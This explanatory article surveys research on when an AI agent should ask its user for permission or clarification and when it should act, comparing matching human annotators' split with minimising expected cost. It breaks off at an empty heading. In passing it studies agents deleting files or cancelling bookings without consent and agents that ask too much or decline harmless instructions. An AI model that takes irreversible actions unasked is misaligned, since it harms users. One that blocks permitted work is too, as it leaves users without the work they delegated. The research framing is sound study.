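# Should an AI agent reproduce human disagreement about when to ask, or take the action with the lowest expected cost?

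## Asking or acting, and two ways to score the choice

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools. It reads a calendar, sends an email or deletes a file, then chooses its next step based on the result. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says agents differ from chatbots because they work out for themselves how to achieve what the user wants. Eventually the agent encounters something the user's instruction did not cover. It can then ask the user or act on its best guess. This choice is the ask-or-act decision, and an agent may face it dozens of times in a long task.

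An agent can ask too often or too rarely. If it asks at every doubt, the user has to do work they wanted to delegate, and Anthropic notes that users sometimes stop paying attention to approval prompts when a task produces many of them. An agent that never asks will eventually do something the user did not want. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search displays one reservation but gives a count of two, so cancelling the displayed one may cancel another Sophia Silva's flight. In the second, a user asks for the deletion of a folder called "Q3 Drafts" and says it is empty, but the folder's record lists one item.

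The agent has options besides asking and simply acting. It can look further, for instance by opening the second reservation. If the action is reversible, it can also act without confirmation and then tell the user what it assumed, which Zhao and colleagues consider legitimate as long as the user still has time to object. But in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), a study of assistants that rely on earlier conversations with the same user, most disagreements between annotators were about this practice. The agent is left with only asking or acting when it has already looked everywhere it can and the action is irreversible.

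### Fact questions and permission questions

An agent may ask because it lacks a fact ("Which of the two reservations do you mean?") or because it needs permission ("May I cancel it?"). It could know everything about a file and still lack the owner's consent to delete it.

A user who answers a factual question has not given permission to act. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a customer-service system that handles the two separately. If a cancellation requires a reason, the agent asks for one, and the customer's reply supplies only that reason. If company policy then forbids the cancellation, the system blocks it. Otherwise, the system shows the customer the exact action, with any consequences that need approval, and waits for explicit confirmation. The confirmation covers a single execution of that action, so the customer has to confirm again if the action changes.

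When an agent is missing a fact, it often has alternatives to asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager with several agents, each of which handles one purchase and lacks one specification, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. An agent can search earlier orders for the specification, ask the manager, or work on the parts of the job that do not need it. Each failed search lowers the chance that the next one will succeed, so searching eventually stops being worthwhile. The model includes separate costs for interrupting the manager, for the manager's time in answering, and for each period in which a purchase stays unfinished. It also assumes that the manager's answers are correct.

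An agent can't look up the answer to a permission question unless the user set a rule in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had participants do something like this by choosing "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for a series of situations. In one, an assistant decides to permanently delete an old record that nobody had asked it to touch. Advance rules have limits, though. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found the same permission acceptable or unacceptable depending on its scope, the task and the environment. People also disagree with one another. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey that asked 203 American adults which data a future assistant could share with which apps, and they agreed unanimously on few of the requests.

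### Who says what the agent should have done

Scoring an agent requires a view of the right choice, which the builder of a test can sometimes fix in advance. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) uses pairs of requests that are identical except that one lacks a piece of information. The agent should act on the complete request and ask about the incomplete one. An agent that always acts scores 50, as does one that always asks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents on office work with email, calendars and support tickets, applies a blunter rule to its ambiguous tasks, counting any change the agent makes before clearing up the ambiguity as a violation. In one of these tasks, the user wants "Alice's Q3 Plan email" forwarded, but the thread contains two messages from Alice with that subject.

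Such designs work because the builder planted the gap and knows where it is. When the question is whether the agent has permission to act, there is often no planted gap, so evaluators turn to annotators. Annotators read a short description of the instruction, the situation and the proposed action, then say what the agent should do. The ask share, s, is the fraction of annotators who say the agent should ask. If four out of ten say so, s is 0.4.

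A common next step is to keep only the majority label, which discards most of that information. The label is "act" at both s = 0.4 and s = 0, so it doesn't distinguish a case where four people in ten dissented from one where everybody agreed. An agent that asks is marked equally wrong in both. Splits of this size are common. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three annotators agreed unanimously on 79 of 156 scenarios and split two to one on another 70, nearly half of the total.

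Some evaluators remove contested cases instead. *AURA-Eval* (2026) collected three independent labels for each sample in its annotation study and dropped three samples because the agent's action had several defensible labels. A benchmark that drops such samples can't test whether an agent acts well when reasonable people disagree. The alternative is to keep a soft label, which records the full distribution of answers, such as 40% ask and 60% act.

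### One invented case, scored twice

The following case and its numbers are invented. A user tells an agent to free up space in a project folder. The agent finds a large file that looks like leftover output from an old job. Its only delete command is permanent. It has checked everything it can and knows which file it would delete and how, so it lacks only the user's consent. It can delete the file now or ask first. Of ten annotators who read the case, four say the agent should ask and six say it should go ahead, so s = 0.4.

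Asking the user costs c = 1, which covers the interruption, the reply and the delay together; Wang and colleagues assign these separate costs. Deleting a file that the user wanted to keep costs C = 20, and the probability that the user wants to keep this file is p = 0.1. Deleting an unwanted file costs nothing. If the agent asks, the user says correctly whether the file can be deleted, and the agent follows the answer.

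Language models usually produce their output with some randomness, so the same agent may ask on one run of the case and delete the file on the next. Its asking rate, q, is the fraction of runs in which it asks when an evaluator runs the same case many times. Measuring q takes a fair number of runs. Zhao and colleagues, who recorded how often agents acted, used 80 runs per agent for each condition, spread over 16 tasks.

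The first way to score the agent is to compare its asking rate with the ask share. The matching score is the squared gap between them:

(q − s)²

Lower is better, and the score is at its best, zero, when q = 0.4. The second way is to add up what the agent's behaviour costs on average:

qc + (1 − q)pC

The first term is the part of the expected cost that comes from runs where the agent asks. The second is the part from runs where it deletes the file without asking, and in one in ten of those it destroys something the user needed. With the numbers above, the formula becomes q + 2(1 − q), which simplifies to 2 − q.

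| Agent | Asking rate q | Matching score | Expected cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always deletes | 0 | 0.16 | 2 | 1 |
| Asks in 40% of runs | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Always asks | 1 | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |

The last column gives the regret, which is the expected cost of what the agent did minus the expected cost of the best available action. The best action is called cost-optimal, or Bayes-optimal in decision theory, and here it is to ask. Under these assumptions, asking has the lower expected cost whenever pC > c, or equivalently whenever the chance of a mistake, p, exceeds c/C. In this case c/C is 0.05 and p is 0.1. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule in terms of the probability of being right: an agent should hand the decision to a human whenever that probability is below 1 − c/C. For the file, this threshold is 0.95 and the agent's probability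 of being right is 0.9.

The agent with the best matching score asks in four runs out of ten, but the agent with the lowest expected cost asks every time. The rest of the ranking also differs. An agent that never asks comes second on matching, well ahead of one that always asks, but it has the highest expected cost of the three. It is also the agent that gets a perfect score against the majority label, since six annotators out of ten would have deleted the file.

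The two scores disagree because the votes affect only the matching score and the costs affect only the expected cost. If the chance of a mistake were 0.02 and the ten annotators voted as before, deleting the file would have an expected cost of 0.4, against 1 for asking. The cost-optimal action would switch from asking to deleting, but the best asking rate under the matching score would still be 0.4. The scores can also agree. If all ten annotators would ask and asking has the lower expected cost, both scores are best when the agent always asks.

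### Matching each case, or only the average

"The agent asks about as often as people would" can mean that the agent's asking rate equals the ask share in every case, or only that the two are equal on average over a set of cases.

In a second invented case, the agent can move the same file to the Trash, where the user can restore it, and only two of ten annotators would ask first. The average ask share over the two cases is 0.3. Suppose an agent never asks before the permanent deletion but asks in 60% of runs before the move to the Trash. Its average asking rate is also 0.3, so it matches the annotators exactly on the overall comparison. But its rate is off by 0.4 in each case, too low for the permanent deletion and too high for the reversible move, and its mean matching score is 0.16.

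Errors do cancel like this in practice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found an example in a related quantity, a model's belief about its own accuracy, which they inferred from how often it passed decisions to a human. For OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, this belief averaged 80%, close to the model's actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

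The two kinds of matching also require different behaviour. An agent can reach an overall asking rate of 0.3 without randomness, by always asking in 30 of every 100 cases and never in the other 70. The matching score, however, measures the match case by case. When s = 0.4, only q = 0.4 brings the squared gap to zero, so to match perfectly the agent has to ask on some runs and delete on others, even when the case is identical.

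That score reflects an aim that *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls distributional pluralism, which is that a model should give each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. Expected cost reflects the older idea that a choice is as good as its likely consequences. The dispute is over which of these should set the target when people disagree about whether an agent ought to ask, or whether their votes should instead be used to estimate the costs. For the file in the project folder, the question is whether the agent should ask in four runs out of ten because four people in ten would, or in every run because asking costs 1 and deleting costs 2.

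## The case for reproducing the split among people

The argument for asking in four runs out of ten comes from research on opinion surveys and labelled training data. Several research groups argue that evaluators should keep the full spread of human answers because reducing it to one answer discards real information. None of the works below defends matching the share of people who would ask as an agent's only target, and most do not concern agents that delete files. The case presented here is therefore a reconstruction that applies their arguments to asking and acting, and it is meant to be as strong as the research allows.

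### What it means to match a population

A typical survey question from Jo (2026), *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, illustrates distributional pluralism as Sorensen and colleagues define it. The question is how much priority the US government should give to spending more on education. About 54% of respondents chose "a top priority", 34% called it important but not a top priority, 8% gave it a lower priority, and 4% said it should not be done. A model that matches these people gives the four answers in roughly those proportions when an evaluator asks it many times, instead of always giving the most popular one.

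Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

The left side is the probability that model M gives answer y to question x, and the right side is the share of people in group g who give that answer. Wu and Bodhwani insist on naming the group, and an example with their numbers shows why. Suppose half of an agent's users are programmers and half are office staff, and 20% of the programmers and 80% of the office staff would ask before a certain deletion. An agent that asks the programmers 80% of the time and the office staff 20% of the time matches the overall rate of 50% exactly, but it is off by 60 percentage points within each group.

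Researchers measure the gap in several ways. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies. With only two answers, ask and act, this comes to |q − s|, so the matching score is its square. Sorensen and colleagues list three other measures. Wasserstein distance counts how much probability would have to move and how far, which suits answers with a natural order, like the four priorities above. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies and weights it by how common each answer is among people:

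s ln(s/q) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − q))

KL divergence is zero when q = s, and it grows without limit as the agent's probability of giving an answer that some people give approaches zero. For the file with s = 0.4, KL divergence is 0.31 if the agent asks in 10% of runs and infinite if it never asks. Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares both distributions with their average. All of these measures give their best score when q = s, and they differ only in how heavily they penalise a gap between q and s.

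Sorensen and colleagues want models to reproduce the spread of views in a population, for moral and practical reasons. Common training methods fit a model to people's average preference and treat the variation as noise, but Sorensen and colleagues regard it as information. They also argue that many societies value competing perspectives for their own sake, and that outcomes become less fair when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. They found that the standard training that turns a raw model into an assistant moves its answers away from the human spread. On international survey questions, the Jensen-Shannon distance between models' answers and those of US respondents rose after this training from 0.43 to 0.56 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma. Those models date from 2024 or earlier.

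### The spread as the correct label

Benchmarks, unlike surveys, usually have an answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) checked the keys of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral permissibility and other people's beliefs. They drew 30 items from each and had 117 participants rate every answer option from 0 to 100. On average, participants agreed with the official label in 69.7% of trials. On a test that separates supportive from unsupportive remarks, agreement was 45%, below the 50% that guessing would give. That test labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

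Ying and colleagues conclude that a benchmark meant to test whether a model behaves like people should use a soft label, the population's distribution of responses, as the correct answer. They object to majority voting because it can align models with the majority at the expense of smaller groups. They call scoring against one fixed label "fundamentally misguided" for judgments that have no independent standard of correctness, such as whether something is socially appropriate.

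*Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) extends the point to a single person, who may choose differently on different days. Suppose someone would delete a file without asking six times out of ten, and an observer sees one of the four times they ask. Ordinary accuracy then scores a model that always predicts "ask" as right and a model with the person's true probabilities as wrong, because the second model's top answer is "delete".

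If the spread is the right standard for evaluation, it is natural to train on it too. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators disagree for good reasons, the distribution of their labels is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of a hidden true label. They tested this on three datasets. In ChaosNLI, 100 annotators per item judged whether one sentence follows from another. In POPQUORN, about seven per item rated how polite a text is. In a set of photographs from CIFAR-10H, selected to include many that people find hard to classify, about 50 labeled each image. For each dataset, they trained one small classifier on the majority label and one on the full distribution, and repeated the comparison with ten random seeds.

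| Dataset | KL divergence, majority label | KL divergence, full distribution | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10H, hard selection | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

Training on the full distribution brought the classifiers closer to the annotators on all three datasets. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but the reductions calculated from its table are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. Accuracy changed significantly only on ChaosNLI, where it rose. The classifiers' uncertainty also tracked the annotators' disagreement better, with the correlation up by 61% on average, although on ChaosNLI it only rose from 0.13 to 0.28. Keeping the minority's votes therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy in classification,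 the only kind of task Singh and colleagues tested.

Language models can also learn to match distributions, but the training can have side effects. Jo trained a small, one-billion-parameter Llama model on 70% of a set of about 1,500 political survey questions. On the questions held back for the final test, the mean Wasserstein distance between the model's answer distribution and the survey's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset. The trained model also did worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A second model, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on that test but could no longer tell a joke, because it consistently stopped before the punchline. Anyone who trained an agent to match the share of people who would ask would have to check what else had changed.

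A model may also be better at describing a split than at reproducing it. Meister and colleagues had models from 2024 and earlier imitate the opinions of particular groups. The average total variation distance between Claude Opus's answers and the groups' actual opinions was 0.226 when the Anthropic model stated the percentages directly, and 0.325 when it wrote out a sequence of 30 sampled answers. Meister and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model should state the distribution and a separate program should sample from it. An agent could likewise estimate that, say, 40% of people would ask, and then use a random number generator to decide whether to ask.

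### From survey answers to asking

The best argument for matching in ask-or-act decisions starts with who sets the costs, because a supposedly neutral rule depends on one group's view of how much a user's attention is worth. In the file case, the cost-optimal agent asks because an interruption costs 1 and a wrong deletion costs 20. If the developer thinks an interruption costs 3, asking has a higher expected cost than deleting, and the same agent never asks. That change reverses the agent's behaviour for all users, though few of them would hear about it.

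Using the share of annotators who would ask doesn't require such a number. Each annotator weighs the interruption against the possible loss in their own way, and the share records the results. Reproducing the split is more attractive when one model serves many users. Among a thousand human assistants, some would ask about the file and others wouldn't, while one model with one rule would treat every user alike. This applies Sorensen and colleagues' worry about monoculture to asking permission.

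Matching also gives the minority some influence over what the agent does. Under the majority label, the agent deletes the file every time, and the votes of the four annotators in ten who would ask have no effect. An agent that matches the split asks in 40% of runs, which can be fair in the way that a lottery can be a fair way to settle a dispute. A defender of matching can also argue that if thoughtful people remain divided after reading the same case, no answer is settled, so an evaluator who marks either choice as simply wrong is claiming to know more than anyone does.

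That last step works better for permission questions than for fact questions. Whether an assistant may delete a leftover file without checking depends partly on what people expect from assistants, which resembles the judgments of social appropriateness that Ying and colleagues discuss. But if an agent finds two reservations under the name Sophia Silva, which one the user meant is a question of fact, and cancelling the wrong one is a mistake regardless of how the annotators voted on whether to ask. Even with the leftover file, whether the user still wants it is a fact that asking would reveal.

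Reporting a split is also different from acting it out. Singh and colleagues say that a model that is "60% confident" on an ambiguous case is more valuable than one that claims certainty. This is plausible for a classifier, because someone can read the 60% and take it into account. An agent's user sees only the result, such as whether a file was deleted. Soft labels give a good reason to want the agent to estimate accurately what share of people would want it to ask, but a defender of matching needs a further reason for the agent to ask at that rate.

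### The safety argument from imitation

One possible reason to reproduce the split is safety. If a careful person almost never causes a disaster, an agent that chooses each action about as often as that person does should rarely cause one either. Nobody would have to list the possible disasters or estimate how bad each would be.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove a version of this in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator learns from one demonstrator in an environment that never resets, so a mistake can have permanent effects. The demonstrator may act partly at random. The main assumption is that the demonstrator's policy (the probability of each action after each possible history) belongs to a known countable set of candidates.

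The imitator gives each candidate policy a weight and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it keeps only the few leading candidates and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it hands the decision to the demonstrator. For example, if one of two remaining candidates gives 0.7 to deleting a file and 0.3 to asking its owner, and the other gives 0.5 to each, the imitator deletes with probability 0.5, asks the owner with probability 0.3, and hands the choice to the demonstrator with probability 0.2. As long as the demonstrator's true policy is among the leading candidates, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be.

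Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over shrinks towards zero as the imitator learns, and that, given a condition that holds with high probability, the imitator's behaviour converges on the demonstrator's. Their main result puts an upper bound on how likely an event can be when the imitator acts, if that event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time. In their toy example, the demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations drift from their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator handed over about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit.

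Applying this result to ask shares requires replacing the demonstrator with a panel of annotators. This is formally possible because the demonstrator may be random, so a panel counts as one demonstrator if a randomly drawn member makes each decision. For the file, this composite demonstrator deletes with probability 0.6 and asks with probability 0.4. The theorems apply to it if its policy is in the candidate set and drawn members answer whenever the imitator hands over a decision.

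They then protect against very little, because the bound covers only events that would be unlikely with the panel in charge. The panel deletes the file without asking 60% of the time, and the user needs it 10% of the time, so the panel destroys a needed file in 6% of cases. Over twenty independent cases, the chance of at least one such loss is 71%. An agent that matched the panel perfectly would run the same risk. If just one panel member in a hundred would wipe a disk without asking, the composite demonstrator has a 1% chance of doing so at each such decision, and a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred independent decisions. A single trusted mentor, chosen for being careful, might never wipe a disk without asking.

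The panel's answers are also hypothetical. When the travel agent picks a restaurant, the client eats there, and her employer can see from her record that clients hardly ever leave. An annotator reads a short description and picks an option, but the choice doesn't affect any real files. Nobody has watched an agent act on those answers on a real computer for a year, so there is no record to show that disasters would be rare.

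Drawing a new annotator for each step can produce behaviour that no annotator would choose. Suppose Anna always makes a backup and then deletes without asking, while Ben never makes a backup but always asks before he deletes. Both are reasonably safe. An agent that follows one of them at random at each step has a one in four chance of following Ben on the backup and Anna on the deletion, so that it deletes the only copy without asking. Anna might well ask if she knew there was no backup, but a short description of the deletion step may not mention that. Ying and colleagues want each simulated person to be internally consistent, with the population's spread coming from differences between people. An agent could do this by imitating one annotator, drawn at random, for a whole task, but annotators who each answer a few isolated cases do not supply enough information for that.

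The matching score is also a poor measure of this kind of safety. Suppose every annotator would ask before wiping a disk, so s = 1, and the agent asks in 99% of runs. Its matching score is 0.0001, which is almost perfect, but in 1% of runs it does something no annotator would do. The imitator uses the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives an action, so it never takes the action if one of those candidates gives it zero probability.

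The two schemes also differ in when the agent asks. The imitator hands control to the demonstrator when it is unsure what they would do, and does so less often as it learns, whereas an agent with a perfect matching score asks in 40% of runs however much it has learned. The theorem therefore supports staying close to one careful person and deferring to them when in doubt, which differs from copying a panel's vote.

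### Limits that its advocates accept

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that gives answers in proportion to their popularity will often give a harmful answer if that answer is popular. They suggest that a window of reasonable answers might reduce the problem. For an agent, this could mean removing unacceptable actions first and then matching how people split among the rest. They also ask who the target population of a general-purpose model should be, and they note that data on response frequencies may not exist for many open-ended questions. An agent in an unfamiliar situation would have to estimate the share of people who would ask before it could match that share.

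They also say that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control, and that distributional pluralism may be unwelcome in settings such as customer support. Agents often do customer support, and the cancellation system described earlier is an example of tight control because it waits for explicit confirmation each time. Their example of distributional pluralism applied to agents' actions is modelling what drivers on a road might do. A self-driving car needs to predict that some drivers will run a red light, but it should not run a matching share of red lights itself.

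Ying and colleagues limit their recommendations to benchmarks that test whether a model resembles people, and say that copying human errors may be counterproductive where a task has a correct answer. Wu and Bodhwani's discussion is the most relevant to the ask-or-act decision. They accept that combining people's judgments into one can be useful when a system must ultimately choose an action, and they treat learning what people believe as a separate problem from deciding how to act on it.

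## The case for the action with the lowest expected cost

If learning what people believe and deciding how to act are separate problems, the agent needs a rule for deciding. The oldest candidate is to take the action with the lowest expected cost. Over a hundred files like the one in the project folder, always asking costs the user 100 in total. Asking in 40% of runs, as often as a panel of annotators would, costs about 160 because the agent destroys about six files that the user needed, and the user gains nothing from the match with the annotators.

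### Where the rule comes from

In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer measured the value of a piece of information by the expected improvement in the decision made with it. C. K. Chow's 1970 rule for pattern recognition is for machines that sort inputs into classes, such as letters of the alphabet. The machine names the most likely class if its probability is high enough and otherwise rejects the case, for instance by passing it to a person. The costs of errors and rejections determine this threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold for handing decisions to a human, 1 − c/C, has the same form.

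Eric Horvitz applied this reasoning to software assistants in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Such an assistant compares the expected utility of doing nothing, starting a dialogue with the user, and acting on its own.

### The asking threshold

As the file case showed, the agent should ask when the expected cost of acting, pC, exceeds the cost of asking, c. In terms of p, this is

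p > c/C

or 0.05 for the file. Choosing at random between asking and deleting has an expected cost somewhere between the two, so it can't beat the cheaper one. Only the ratio of the costs matters, and a developer can count them in minutes, money or points without changing the threshold.

This calculation omits the option of keeping the file without asking. Keeping an unwanted file also has a cost, say 3, because the user wanted more space. The expected cost is then 20p for deleting, 1 for asking, and 3(1 − p) for keeping the file.

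| Probability that the user wants the file | Delete | Ask | Leave it | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 1 | 2.94 | Delete |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.70 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 16.00 | 1 | 0.60 | Leave it |

Deleting has the lowest expected cost when p is below 0.05, asking when p is between 0.05 and about 0.67, and leaving the file when p is above that. The range for asking is centred below 0.5 because a wrong deletion does far more harm than leftover clutter. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version. If the expected utility of each option is a straight line in some probability, the best option can change only where two lines cross. Horvitz's comparison of inaction, dialogue and action is one instance.

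### When the user's answer may be wrong

So far the user has always answered correctly. Suppose instead that the answer is wrong with probability e, and that an agent that follows a wrong answer incurs the cost C. Asking then has an expected cost of c + eC, so the agent should ask when

pC > c + eC, or p > c/C + e

With e = 0.06, the threshold for the file rises from 0.05 to 0.11, and the agent should delete the file without asking.

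*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a result of the same form for an agent that remembers its user's preferences. When the agent reads a statement that contradicts its memory, it has to decide whether the user has changed their mind or an attacker planted the statement, for example in a document the agent retrieved. Let κ be the cost of a question as a fraction of the cost of an error, and ε the probability that the answer is wrong. An agent that follows the answer should ask when its chance of error without asking exceeds κ + ε. Since κ corresponds to c/C and ε to e, this is the threshold above.

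The proof assumes that the two explanations are equally likely beforehand and that wrong answers are equally likely in both directions. An agent that combines the answer with what it already knows may do better than one that simply obeys it, and may find more questions worth asking. Hossain and colleagues stress that the accuracy of the answers is an assumption, so the theorem isn't evidence of how accurately real users reply.

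With a delete command, the two kinds of wrong answer have very different costs. A user who wrongly says "keep it" ends up with some clutter, while a user who wrongly approves the deletion loses a file they need. Ignoring the clutter, let e be the probability that the user approves the deletion of a file they need. Asking then costs c + peC, and the threshold becomes

p > c / (C(1 − e))

At e = 0.06 the threshold is about 0.053, and the agent should still ask. If the user approves half of such prompts without reading them, the threshold rises to 0.1, and asking about the file has the same expected cost as not asking. An agent that asks about everything gets its user into the habit of clicking "yes", which makes its important questions less useful.

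### What a question is worth

A threshold is enough if the agent has one question and the answer settles the matter. An agent that books a flight could ask about the price, the airline or the number of stops, and no single answer tells it everything. The value of information covers such cases. Let b(θ) be the probability the agent gives to the user having intent θ, and let U(θ, a) be how good action a is if that is the intent. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

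V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

If it asks question q and hears answer y, it revises its beliefs to b_y and chooses again, so it can then expect V(b_y). Before asking, it doesn't know the answer, so it averages over the possible answers according to how likely each one is:

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent finds the question with the highest VoI(q) − c. If the result is positive, it asks that question, updates its beliefs and repeats the calculation. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

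For the file at p = 0.1, the best action without asking is to delete it, which has an expected utility of −2. A correct answer lets the agent do what the user wants with no further loss, so the answer raises expected utility by 2, while asking the question lowers it by 1.

An informative question has no value if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. Suppose the file is equally likely to come from a job run in March or one run in April, and the user wants it with probability 0.12 if it is from March and 0.08 if it is from April. Asking which job it came from would improve the agent's estimate of whether the user wants the file. But deleting the file has a lower expected cost than leaving it in both cases, so the agent would delete it whatever the answer.

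The calculation covers only the next question, so it can undervalue questions that help in combination. For example, an agent might delete a file only if a backup exists and is readable. If learning just one of these facts wouldn't change its decision, each question gets a value of zero, even when asking both would be worthwhile.

### Building it with language models

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned these formulas into an algorithm that needs no extra training. The language model first gives a probability for each possible intent. For each of a small set of yes/no or multiple-choice questions, it predicts how likely the user is to give each answer. It then adds an imagined answer to the conversation and gives the intent probabilities again. These estimates serve as the beliefs in the formula, and the agent keeps asking until no question is worth its cost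 or it reaches a limit. The experiments used fixed lists of possible actions and questions, so they tested when to ask, not how to phrase a question.

The experiments used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains:

- In Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess earned 1 point.
- In the medical version, it chose among 15 diseases based on real conversations between doctors and patients, and a correct diagnosis earned 10 points.
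- In the flight task, it saw a user's choices in five earlier rounds and predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer.
- In the online shop, it had to buy a product after the researchers had removed details such as size and colour from the request.

Dong and colleagues compared their agent with four others. One never asked, one asked a fixed number of questions, and one was told to ask when unsure. The fourth asked until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold, which the researchers tuned for each task and each cost. A single confidence threshold can't suit both guessing games. If questions cost the same in both, the agent should be surer before it names a disease than before it names an animal, because more is at stake.

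The value-of-information agent matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With Gemini on the combined animal and medical games, it earned 5.01 points when each question cost 0.05, against 3.65 for the best alternative. But at 0.10 per question it earned 1.38 against 2.28, and at 0.20 it earned −0.96, where an agent that never asks gets 0. An agent with accurate beliefs would do at least as well on average as one that never asks, because it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost. This one probably overestimated the value of its questions. It estimated their value from answers the model simulated and probabilities the model stated, and those probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

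*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that also considers that the user may correct the agent after it acts. The agent keeps a few weighted guesses, written in ordinary language, about what the user wants. It then runs two simulations. In one, it asks, hears the answer and acts. In the other, it acts, may receive a correction and acts again. It asks only if the first is worth more after subtracting the user's effort. In the file case, if the agent can move the file to the Trash and the user can restore it at a cost of 2, C falls from 20 to 2. The expected cost of deleting then falls to 0.2, and asking is no longer worthwhile.

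One test used a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. When the agent's first answer was final, REVOIR gave better answers than agents that reasoned step by step and decided for themselves when to ask. Two methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty gave answers nearly as good, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR, running on a small Llama model, needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method. Extra reasoning was no substitute, since GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low.

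The other test involved cooking tasks in a simulated household, where the user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, which asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asks by about six points, but only when it had other users' preferences as examples. Without them, the two roughly tied, and REVOIR asked one eleventh as many questions. These users were simulated as well. For the factual questions, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was acceptable in 72 of 89 cases. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues name trials with real users as an important next step.

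### A robot that can also refuse

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies the cost rule to robots that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The operator fills in a table of costs:

| | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability π, or unsafe. Using the costs in the table, executing it has an expected cost of 20(1 − π), and asking has an expected cost of π + 2(1 − π). Executing has the lower expected cost when π exceeds 18/19, or about 94.7%. If the operator raises the cost of an unsafe execution from 20 to 100, the threshold rises to about 99.0%, so the robot asks more often. It doesn't refuse more often, because the choice between asking and refusing doesn't depend on the cost of executing.

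Asking about an unsafe instruction has an expected cost of 2, which includes the risk of a bad answer. The question itself costs 1. The other 1 is the loss Derner would expect if the person insisted and the robot then obeyed one time in twenty.

To estimate the probabilities, CATWAY has a language model classify the instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk once. A statistical model fitted on 432 household instructions combines the results. Derner tested the system on written instructions, without a robot, using three small language models with and without a reasoning step. On 441 new household instructions, CATWAY's average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.83 for a prompt that asked the model to choose between the three actions and 0.57 for a prompt that also stated the costs. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests, but it also carried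 out fewer of the clear, harmless household instructions, 72% compared with 92% for the simpler prompt.

CATWAY's advantage was smaller on two new kinds of robot and on smart-home instructions written by other researchers. Its cost there was significantly lower than that of the prompt with the costs in only 4 of 12 comparisons, and did not differ significantly from that of two simpler rules fitted to the same household data. Derner also discloses that he defined the candidate versions of the system after seeing test results, so the household figures may somewhat overstate its performance.

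### When nobody knows the costs

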